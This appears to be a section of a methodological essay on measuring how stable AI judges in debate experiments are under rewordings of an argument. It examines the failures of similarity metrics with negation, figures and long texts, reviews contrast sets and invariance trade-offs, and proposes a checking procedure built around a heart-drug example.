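A language model that reads both sentences together has an advantage over an embedding model, which encodes each separately. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) found that even Llama 3 8B, a small model, could tell negated from plain sentences quite well when it saw them in pairs. But current models may not handle negation reliably. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) asked eight models questions and then the negated versions. The models changed their answers only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time, and the problem affected GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 too. This is indirect evidence about raters, because answering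 a negated question is a different task from rating two sentences side by side.

### Figures and swapped roles

Embedding models are worse at detecting a changed number than their general performance would suggest. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 models on a retrieval task where the right and wrong texts differed in their numbers. Their average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. Embedding models built from large language models reached 0.56, about five percentage points better than the older type. The models also represented 8% and 0.08 differently, so they can distinguish two forms of the same quantity even when they fail to distinguish different quantities.

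*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) suggests a reason. For 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on their spelling than on their size. By spelling, 40 is closer to 400 than to 39. But in the drug argument, changing 40 heart attacks to 39 is trivial, while changing 40 to 400 would make the drug disastrous.

Similarity measures have also long had trouble with swapped roles. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a dataset of 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words, and only some of the pairs are paraphrases. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so their Jaccard similarity is 1. The best classifiers of the time, trained on earlier collections of paraphrases, were right on fewer than 40% of the new pairs. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised this to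 85%, but models that couldn't use a word's wider context still failed.

Similarity scores also did poorly on these pairs. Morris measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, the rate was 0.827 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.764 for BERTScore. On PAWS, the rates fell to 0.608 and 0.662.

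Recent results are not much better. *LexFlip* includes an edit that swaps the parties to a legal rule, so that a duty or right belongs to the wrong side. The average margin for this edit was 0.035, compared with 0.333 for the kind of reversal the measures detected best. An experimenter can't rely on these scores to detect an edit that swaps the treated and untreated patients.

### One altered sentence in a long text

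Reversing the meaning of one line lowers the similarity score less in a longer text. Suppose a text's vector is the average of its sentences' vectors, which are equal in length and at right angles to one another. If an editor replaces one of n sentences with a new one whose vector has the same length and is at right angles to all the original vectors, the cosine between the old and new texts is (n − 1)/n. This is 0.75 for four sentences and 0.98 for fifty, whatever the replaced sentence said. Real embedding models are more complicated, but the effect also appears in practice.

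*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the embedding model SONAR and a long sentence about university grant funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so by this measure the negation was the smaller edit.

One remedy is to compare only the text around each change. Some attacks on classifiers used a 15-word window around each swapped word. Morris decided against this because both measures were trained on full inputs. A window would also miss why a change matters when that depends on distant text, as when an editor replaces a technical term in one premise but leaves it in another.

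The same dilution affects omissions. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of software that reconstructs language from brain recordings, warns that embedding scores can penalise dropped content too little. In that study, fixed outputs that did not use the recordings still earned BERTScores well above zero.

To test how measures respond to added and missing text, *SAGE* (2025) compared their scores with a target,

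similarity = 1 − p/(1 + p),

where p is the relative size of the change. Measures earned up to 1 for following this curve. When the test inserted filler text, Jaccard similarity scored 0.94 to 0.97, well ahead of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large at 0.74 to 0.78. When it removed text, the two were about level.

The result for insertion is less impressive than it looks, because the Jaccard similarity must equal the target when no word repeats. If an editor adds new words amounting to a share p of the original, both are exactly 1/(1 + p). The target also depends only on the amount of text changed, so changing a quarter of an argument should give 0.8 whether the affected lines are the main evidence or a polite introduction.

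Models' similarity ratings also agree less with human ratings when the texts are longer. Frank and Afli compared three models' ratings with human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the pairs in the same order. The correlation was above 0.80 on average for sentences of fewer than ten words and 0.64 for texts of twenty words or more. In one collection, it was only 0.32 for the longer sentences.

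*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) offers a way to test a rater on longer texts before using it. A program alters one sentence in a document by negating it, swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place or date. It also varies how much text surrounds the altered sentence. Swapping "and" with "or" is especially relevant to debate because it can change the rule M_D, and with it ρ, while leaving both subclaims in place.

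### Why a threshold does not carry over

To define a neighbourhood, an experimenter has to choose the lowest similarity that counts as close. Results from a study of conversation, *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (Umair and de Ruiter, 2026), might seem to provide a cut-off. Umair and de Ruiter compared each of 78 short phrases, such as "was a really tough experience", with a paraphrase and with an unrelated phrase. The average cosine similarity was 0.861 for the paraphrases and 0.654 for the unrelated phrases, and the paraphrase was closer in 77 of the 78 cases.

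A cut-off of 0.75 lies between these averages, but it wouldn't work with every model. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), random pairs of online comments had an average cosine of 0.924 with the model DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet, so the average random pair would pass the cut-off with DeBERTa.

Text length affects similarity scores even when the model stays the same. The study cut 20,000 comments to their first 10 words, then their first 20, and so on up to 150. With BGE, average similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, although the authors and topics stayed the same. With DeBERTa it rose from 0.904 to 0.968, and only mpnet stayed nearly flat. An experimenter who set a threshold using single lines and applied it to whole arguments could accept many more edits than intended.

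Thresholds for model raters have the same problem. Frank and Afli had four models rate one set of paraphrases on the scale from 0 to 5, and their average ratings ranged from 4.22 to 4.68. If an experimenter required an average of 4.5, the paraphrases would pass with two raters and fail with the other two.

Researchers have set similarity thresholds inconsistently. Morris lists attacks that used the same encoder with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 in one case and 0.5 in two others, and notes that 0.8 on that encoder might correspond to 0.5 on BERTScore. Raina and Gales later trained a program to predict which texts an attacker could flip with a small edit. The program worked on a classifier it had not seen, but not on a new method of attack. They attribute that failure to the attack methods' inconsistent definitions of a small change.

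Scores from different measures are more comparable when each measure is rescaled, as in *LexFlip*, so that unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. On that scale, Umair and de Ruiter's paraphrases score (0.861 − 0.654)/(1 − 0.654) = 0.60, and the legal reversals in *LexFlip* score 0.98 with BERTScore. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ. But if both kinds of pair had these scores in a single experiment, any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrases would also accept the reversals.

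### Agreement with ratings

Researchers often defend a similarity measure by showing that it agrees with ratings. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) do this thoroughly in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, which uses cosine distance to track how far the content of long conversations among language models moves. They divided the conversations into stretches of ten rounds, sorted all possible pairs of stretches by distance into five groups of equal size, and drew 40 pairs at random from each group. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then rated the 200 pairs from 1 to 5 for similarity in meaning, without seeing the distances.

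The rank correlation between distance and rated similarity was −0.861 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.717 for Claude Opus 5, so pairs that were further apart tended to get lower ratings. This supports Kong and colleagues' use of the measure to detect broad movements in content.

It tells us much less about small edits. Suppose a measure always put a pair in the correct fifth of the range but ordered the pairs within each fifth at random. Its rank correlation with the truth would still be 0.96, because most of the variation is between the fifths. Nearly all the edits in a judge experiment would fall in the closest fifth, where the measure's ordering is random. Testing a measure for such an experiment would require comparing a faithful rewording of a line with a one-word change that reverses the line's meaning.

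The ratings were also too coarse to distinguish small differences. The two models agreed on the score for 68% of the pairs, and a five-point scale leaves little room between "mostly similar" and "highly similar". Kong and colleagues separately asked whether the stretches had the same main topic. For Claude Opus 5, distance was related to topic about as strongly (−0.731) as to meaning (−0.717). A measure that tracked little besides topic might therefore have passed the same check, and it could treat a drug argument and its reversal as close because they have the same topic.

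In Frank and Afli's comparison of models with people, the best rater, Gemma 3 27B, had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with human ratings, and all three models made smaller errors on pairs that people had rated 4 or above. The smaller errors are somewhat encouraging about the close end of the scale, but people had already found those pairs nearly equivalent, so they don't show whether a model would wrongly give a 4 to a reversal.

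### Cosines, angles and metrics

The usual semantic distance, 1 − cos(u, v), is not a metric, because it breaks the triangle inequality. For three vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance from the first to the second is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, and the distance from the second to the third is the same. These add up to 0.586, which is less than the distance of 1 from the first to the third.

When an experiment makes several edits in a row, the cosine distance between the first and last versions can be larger than the sum of the distances between successive versions. Suppose each of ten edits produces a version that has a cosine of 0.98 with the previous one, a distance of 0.02. These distances sum to 0.2. But a cosine of 0.98 is an angle of about 11.5°, and ten such steps in one direction add up to 115°, where the cosine is −0.42 and the distance is 1.42.

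The angle itself satisfies the triangle inequality (for example, 45° + 45° = 90°). So does the straight-line distance between vectors of length 1, which equals √(2 − 2 cos(u, v)). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures semantic distance as 1 minus the cosine, but uses the square-root form for another measure that is meant to be a true metric. The angle, the straight-line distance and 1 minus the cosine all rank pairs of texts in the same order. Switching to the angle therefore doesn't change which edits are closest, but it does make it valid to limit the total change over several steps by adding up the distance of each step.

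Among word-based measures, one minus the Jaccard similarity satisfies the triangle inequality, but edit distance divided by the length of the longer text does not. If A and B are different words, the distance from "A B" to "A B A" is 1/3 and the distance from "A B A" to "B A" is also 1/3, but the distance from "A B" to "B A" is 1.

A metric on embeddings is not a metric on meanings, which would have to put texts with the same meaning at distance zero and texts with different meanings some distance apart. In the grant money example, the harmless insertion is about 16° from the original and the negation about 11°. These angles obey the triangle inequality, but they are distances between one model's embeddings, and the geometry doesn't require a different meaning to be further away than a different wording. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) also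 argues that the cosine need not be the right way to compare sentence embeddings.

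## Choosing and testing a neighbourhood for judge experiments

If a similarity score is to define the neighbourhood, texts with high scores should usually get the same verdict. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI judges in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took instructions for marking answers, such as "Is the response understandable?", and had Claude 3 Opus write four new versions of each. Five models then marked the same answers using the original and all four new versions.

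The new versions were close to the originals in meaning by most tests. Their average cosine similarity was 0.93, but their Jaccard similarity was only 0.38, so much of the wording had changed. Three people rated each pair on how far both versions specified the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The team did not test whether the versions entailed each other.

They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When a model marked the same answers repeatedly under one version of the instructions, kappa was 0.89. Across versions, it averaged 0.40 in their main results, and they also report an overall figure as low as 0.24. Ten human annotators, who marked 650 items under the same sets of instructions, reached 0.80. Rewording therefore seems to have affected the models much more than the people.

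The similarity score did not predict which versions would agree. All the scores lay between 0.92 and 0.95, while kappa ranged from 0 to 0.7. The correlation between the two was −0.11 (p = 0.157) and the rank correlation was −0.15 (p = 0.022), so versions with higher similarity scores tended to agree slightly less.

A range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation. Suppose similarity and agreement have a correlation R over all texts, and a sample has only a fraction k of the usual spread in similarity. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, the expected correlation in the sample is

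Rk / √(1 − R² + R²k²).

With R = 0.8 and k = 0.1, this comes to 0.13. The result is therefore only weak evidence on whether a similarity of 0.95 is safer than one of 0.5. But an experimenter would probably accept everything above 0.92, and within that band the score did not help in choosing versions.

The other caution is that Subasic and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions and left the answers alone. An instruction applies to every answer, so a small change in it can shift all the marks. One of their versions asked whether a response was "clear and easy to comprehend". They point out that a reader might think the extra words set a higher standard. Rewording one line of an argument could have a smaller effect, or a larger one if the line is important.

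In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) also reworded only the instructions. They gave 25 AI judges 880 items, each with two wordings of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" After they subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself on identical prompts, rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 percentage points when judges chose the more relevant of two passages, and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

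Most of the larger figure came from the five-point scale. Merging the five ratings into "high" and "low" shrank the loss by about 59%. A judge in a debate experiment who reports a probability has a much finer scale and will almost always change the number a little, so the size of the change is more informative than whether there was one.

JudgeSense also shows that one bad edit can distort a benchmark's results. The researchers withdrew an earlier version partly because one instruction had swapped the meanings of the two answers, which made every judge look less stable. In the new version, a program checks that both instructions in a pair call for the same set of answers in the same direction and use the vocabulary of the task. However, no independent reader has rated the 40 pairs, so some may still call for slightly different judgements.

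Based on both studies, an experiment on arguments should give the judge identically worded instructions in every condition.

### Rewording the text under judgement

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tests four AI judges using a program of the same name, which alters the text a judge marks. The tests covered several collections, including argumentative essays by school students, which the judges scored from 1 to 6. Each test of an edit to the essays used ten samples. The table averages the results for the four judges.

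| Change to the essay | Scores that matched the expected one | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 37.5% | 0.83 |
| Layout, three tests | 35%, 52.5% and 40% | 1.30, 0.50 and 0.68 |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 0.95 |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | 0.83 |

The layout tests changed blank lines, spacing within lines, or indentation, and left every word in place. Dev and colleagues conclude that such changes hurt judges more than changes of wording do, and the middle column supports this. But judges did about as badly on exact copies as on the altered layouts. The tests compare a judge's score with the expected score, not with the score it gave the original, so a judge that was wrong from the start fails every test.

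The last column shows that the average error was smaller in two of the three layout tests than for paraphrases, which suggests that judges missed the exact score more often but by less. In FORTRESS, a collection of responses to requests that bear on national security and public safety, judges were instead right more often after changes of layout (72.5% to 82.5% of the time) than after paraphrase (57.5%). With so few texts per test, these differences are weak evidence either way. It still seems wise to treat layout as its own kind of edit, and to keep it fixed when testing the others.

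*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found no clear effect of rewording. Its judges had to identify the step at which an AI system's reasoning went wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro reworded the reasoning at that step in 285 records. GPT-4.1 then found the right step in 178 records, up from 174 before the rewording, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 168, up from 167. Both changes could easily be due to chance. Accuracy can hide instability, though, because verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out.

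The closest work on single arguments with human readers concerns emotion. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) had GPT-4o make emotional arguments calmer and plain ones more emotional without changing their claims. Their 250 test cases were in English and German, and 150 came from parliamentary debates. Crowd workers rated a sample of 50 rewritten arguments 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the same content, where 4 allowed minor differences in detail.

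Readers compared each version of an argument, original and rewritten, with another argument for the same side and said which was more convincing. Comparing the two versions directly might have led them to apply their opinions about whether emotion belongs in an argument. The ranking stayed the same in over half of the cases. When it changed, extra emotion helped more often than it hurt. A ranking is a coarse measure, because an argument far ahead of its rival can become much less convincing and still come first.

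No published experiment appears to have given human judges neutral paraphrases of the arguments in a debate. Liu and colleagues came closest, but they rewrote speeches to exploit biases and kept the versions that moved an AI judge.

Rewriting one side's speeches and leaving the other side's unchanged, as they did, can also create mismatches that don't arise in a single argument. Suppose an opponent of the heart drug says, "My colleague keeps repeating the word 'randomised'." If an editor has changed the defender's line to "Chance decided which patients got the drug", the reply no longer fits, and the judge may mark the opponent down for it. An experimenter who edits a debate has to check every later speech that quotes or answers the edited line.

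### Too wide and too narrow

A neighbourhood that is too wide contains edits that change the evidence, so a careful judge will respond to them and look unstable. If the neighbourhood is too narrow, it contains only trivial edits, such as replacing "got" with "received", and a judge who hardly reads the argument will pass.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the same problem in programs that classify images. Write f(x) for the program's answer to x, O(x) for the correct answer, and r for the radius of the neighbourhood. For an edited version x′ within distance r of x, there are two kinds of error:

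- **Sensitivity error:** f(x′) ≠ f(x), although O(x′) = O(x).
- **Invariance error:** f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

Researchers who test only for sensitivity errors usually assume that the correct answer is the same throughout the neighbourhood. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input with the same correct answer as x is closer to x than any input with a different one. If the distance is not aligned, some radius will exclude a change that keeps the correct answer but include one that alters it.

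Counting words gives a distance of this kind. The reversal with "not" is one word away from the original line and the faithful paraphrase about chance is seven words away, so a radius of 7 includes both. Any radius below 1 includes only the original.

Tramèr and colleagues showed the consequences with handwritten digits. One program was mathematically guaranteed to keep the right answer on 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 of the full brightness range. That is 102 of the 255 levels, compared with the radius of 3 in the earlier example of a safe neighbourhood. The researchers then made images within this limit that people read as a different digit. The program gave the same answer as people on 60% of the images made by an automatic method and on only 12% of those made by hand. It had passed the stability test partly because it did not respond to changes that turned one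 digit into another.

They also found that programs trained to resist larger changes disagreed with people more often on such images. Training a debate judge to keep its verdict throughout a badly chosen neighbourhood could have the same effect.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the original task. If we had an aligned distance for arguments and one example of each correct verdict, we could judge any new argument by checking which example it was closer to, and we would not need a judge.

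This result concerns a distance that works for every possible input. An experimenter who tests a judge on four lines about a heart drug only needs to know what certain edits do to those lines, which people can check directly.

### Pairing edits that should and should not matter

An experiment can reveal both kinds of error only if it includes both kinds of edit. Stability tests tend to leave out edits that change the correct answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) supplies them in the form of contrast sets, which are groups of texts that differ slightly from an original and usually have a different correct answer.

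In one of their examples, a program has to decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The claim is that uniforms should be worn at school, and the statement opposes it by saying that uniforms draw attention to the social divisions they are meant to remove. Changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim makes the same statement support it.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing datasets and found that leading models of the time did up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests. They also proposed a score called contrast consistency, which gives a model credit for a set only if it answers every item correctly. For a debate judge, a set could contain an original line, a faithful rewording and a reversal. A judge who never changes the verdict would fail this set, as would one who changes it after every edit.

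"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" let experts decide how far an edited text could be from the original. The experts wrote texts that seemed to them similar to the original but different in an important way. The paper advises them to list the phenomena they want to test before writing, and not to look at a model's answers while they write, because the set would then reflect that model's particular weaknesses. A contrast set can show that a model is wrong near a given text, but passing it can't show that the model is right about everything nearby.

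The Judge Reliability Harness also includes reversals, in which a model rewrites a response so that the correct verdict changes, and the judge's verdict should change too. On FORTRESS, the judges did this only 50% of the time on average, although they gave the right answer about 80% of the time after two of the three layout changes. Testing layout alone would have made these judges look more dependable than they were. Dev and colleagues didn't run the reversals on the student essays.

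In the drug argument, a good pair consists of a rewording and a reversal that look alike on the page.

| Original line | Edit that should leave the verdict alone | Edit that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The trial was randomised. | Chance decided which patients got the drug. | Doctors decided which patients got the drug. |
| 40 in 1,000 treated patients had a heart attack, against 60 in 1,000 untreated. | 960 in 1,000 treated patients had no heart attack, against 940 in 1,000 untreated. | 940 in 1,000 treated patients had no heart attack, against 960 in 1,000 untreated. |
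| The difference is not chance. | Chance does not explain the difference. | Chance does explain the difference. |
| The trial's patients resemble ours. | Patients in the trial are like ours. | Patients in the trial are unlike ours. |

The two edits in each row differ by a word or two and are about equally far from the original in wording. If a judge lowers the verdict for both, the unfamiliar phrasing may be responsible. If the judge lowers it only for the right-hand edit, the judge has probably understood the line.

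### Four ways to draw the boundary

An experimenter can define the neighbourhood by a similarity score, a list of permitted edits, the agreement of human readers, or the credences of readers other than the judge.

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score above a threshold | Can sort thousands of edits cheaply | Accepts small reversals and rejects some faithful rewrites |
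| List of permitted edits | States exactly what the experiment tested | Leaves out every edit not on the list |
| Human agreement | Takes context and purpose into account | Is slow, and readers can overlook the same things as the judge |
| Readers' credences | Measures size on the same scale as the theory | Misses edits that change how much a line matters |

The tests of negation and changed figures showed why a score is the weakest of these as a definition. However, a low Jaccard similarity does show that a paraphrase has changed the wording, which is useful if the other checks confirm that the meaning is the same.

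A list might permit switching between active and passive voice, converting a count of heart attacks into a count of patients without one, or reordering the lines. If an experiment compares two complete answers, the list could also include swapping their order. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that even the best AI judges they tested gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, and that people were inconsistent in about a third of complex ones. A list lets anyone see which edits the result covers. Each edit still needs checking in context, because replacing a word with a synonym can preserve the meaning of one premise but break its link to another.

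Whether readers judge two versions equivalent depends on what they are asked. Morris and colleagues give the example of classifying a passage as modern or older English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer. Similarly, if debaters disagree over whether a trial report used the word "significant", paraphrasing the quotation can remove the evidence. Asking readers whether both versions should get the same verdict covers such cases, but asking only about meaning does not.

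Credences measure the size of a change, while the other three methods mostly give a yes or no. Only credences connect directly to ε and ρ. But they can miss an edit that changes how large a benefit appears, such as converting 40 and 60 into 960 and 940.

These weaknesses differ enough that combining the methods helps. A list can supply the edits, and readers can confirm which ones keep the content. The credences then measure how large each edit is.

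### Sampled edits and the worst edit

Once the boundary is set, the experimenter can test random edits from inside it or search for the one that moves the verdict most. Searching fits the theory better, because ρ-stability covers every pattern of errors up to the limit ε, including the most damaging one, and a debater rewarded for winning will look for the most effective wording. Random edits can easily miss that wording. If one faithful edit in a hundred changes the verdict, a random sample of twenty has only an 18% chance of including one.

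However, a search also finds edits that should have been excluded from the neighbourhood. Suppose 1,000 edits pass the checks, but 20 of them reverse the meaning. A good judge changes the verdict for all 20 and, wrongly, for 5 of the 980 faithful edits. In a random sample, about 2.5% of edits change the verdict, so the judge looks fairly stable. A search for edits that change the verdict returns the same 25 cases, and 80% of them are the experimenter's errors.

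Morris and colleagues measured how much the boundary matters. They compared two programs that look for word swaps that fool a classifier of film reviews, one simple and one with a far more thorough search.

| Limits on the edits | Success of simple search | Success of thorough search |
|---|---|---|
| Original, lenient | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Strict | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Under the strict limits, the thorough search had a success rate 1.4 percentage points higher than the simple one, but it queried the classifier about 4,400 times per review, compared with 27. Tightening the limits changed the success rate by about 80 points. The program with the simple search had earlier reported more successes because it accepted looser edits, but researchers had credited its search.

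A worst-case result means little unless readers know which edits were allowed. After the search, people should also recheck the worst edits without knowing how the judge responded to them. They may reject an edit because it changes the meaning, but not because it changed the verdict.

The judge's verdicts can guide the search without making the test circular, as long as they don't decide which edits belong to the neighbourhood. Even a thorough search gives only a lower bound on how much an edit in the neighbourhood can change the verdict, since it may miss the edit with the largest effect. It therefore makes sense to report the average change over random edits alongside the largest change the search found.

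### A specification for the drug argument

The proposed procedure below combines these pieces for the argument that the drug prevents heart attacks. Nobody has tested it.

1. **Fix everything that should stay the same.** This includes the judge's instructions, the layout, the conclusion and the opponent's speeches. Record the background that readers may rely on. Here they know that the counts are exact, that the researchers know what happened to every patient, and that "randomised" means chance assigned the treatment.
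2. **Generate candidates for each kind of edit.** A language model writes rewordings of each line. A program converts the figures, moves lines and deletes them one at a time. For each faithful candidate, someone writes a partner that ought to lower the verdict.
3. **Test entailment in both directions.** The test compares whole arguments, with the recorded background, and uses the lower of the two scores. Candidates that pass both ways go into the group that should leave the verdict alone. Those that pass one way, such as deletions and added hedges, go into a group with a predicted direction. Partners should fail both ways.
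4. **Check figures and small words.** A program lists each number with the group of patients it describes, because swapping the 40 and the 60 leaves the numbers themselves unchanged. It also lists negations, hedges, quantifiers and causal verbs, and flags any difference for a person to examine.
5. **Ask one panel about sameness.** These readers see both versions of the argument and rate, from 1 to 5, whether the two should get the same verdict. An average of 4 or more counts as agreement, the level Morris and colleagues used for whether an edit preserved meaning.
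6. **Ask another panel for credences.** For a rewording, they read each version of the line by itself, with other material in between, and give a credence in the original subclaim. For edits that work across lines, they read the whole argument.
7. **Close the list before the judge sees it.** Neither panel should include the judge or, for an AI judge, closely related models.

Keeping the panels separate matters because someone who has just compared two wordings may try to give them the same credence. The entailment test and the check on figures come first because they use few resources and leave the readers fewer candidates to rate.

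Suppose the readers are doctors in a general hospital and six candidates produce the following results. The numbers are invented to show how the checks work together.

| Candidate | Entailment | Figures and small words | Sameness | Average change in credence | Verdict should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chance decided which patients got the drug" | Both ways | No difference | 4.6 | 0.02 | Stay the same |
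| 960 without a heart attack, against 940 | Both ways | Figures convert exactly | 4.2 | 0.01 | Stay the same |
| Last line moved to the top | Both ways | No difference | 4.8 | 0.01 | Stay the same |
| "The trial's patients broadly resemble ours" | One way | Hedge added | 3.5 | 0.08 | Fall slightly |
| Last line deleted | One way | Nothing added | 2.4 | 0.10 | Fall or stay the same |
| "The researchers picked the patients at random" | Neither way | No difference | 2.9 | 0.15 | (excluded) |

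The last candidate confuses picking patients with assigning the drug. The program doesn't flag it, because it contains no new figure, hedge or negation, but it fails the entailment check. It isn't a clean reversal either, so the experimenter can't clearly predict the verdict and drops it.

If a judge treats errors as independent, an edit can move the verdict by no more than the sum of the changes in the credences, as derived earlier. The first candidate changes only one credence, by 0.02, so if the judge's verdict falls from 0.80 to 0.55, the fall is more than ten times the limit based on other readers' credences. For the line with "broadly", the limit is 0.08, so a fall to 0.73 is within it but a fall to 0.50 is not.

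With the second candidate, readers believe the figures equally in both forms, so the allowance is only 0.01, but 960 against 940 may look like a smaller benefit. If the judge's verdict drops by 0.20, the credences don't explain the drop. The entailment test and the sameness rating still justify counting it as an error, provided that the judge has no reason to infer anything from the choice of form. Asking the judge how large a benefit the figures show would reveal whether the arithmetic was the problem.

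The experimenter then reports the results separately for each kind of edit. Suppose 90 rewordings each move the verdict by 0.01 and ten equivalent forms each move it by 0.30. The overall average is about 0.04, which would make the judge look steady and hide its serious weakness in handling figures. The report should also give, for each kind, the largest change found and the share of paired reversals that lowered the verdict. If rewordings hardly move the verdict and only 30% of reversals lower it, the judge is probably not responding to what the argument says.

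A result in this form might be that, with hospital doctors as the comparison readers, no accepted rewording of this argument moved the judge's verdict by more than 0.06, but one conversion of the figures moved it by 0.30. An experimenter can reuse the list of edits and the checks for a new argument, but has to collect the ratings and credences again, because they would be different for a panel of statisticians or for an argument in which the last line matters less.
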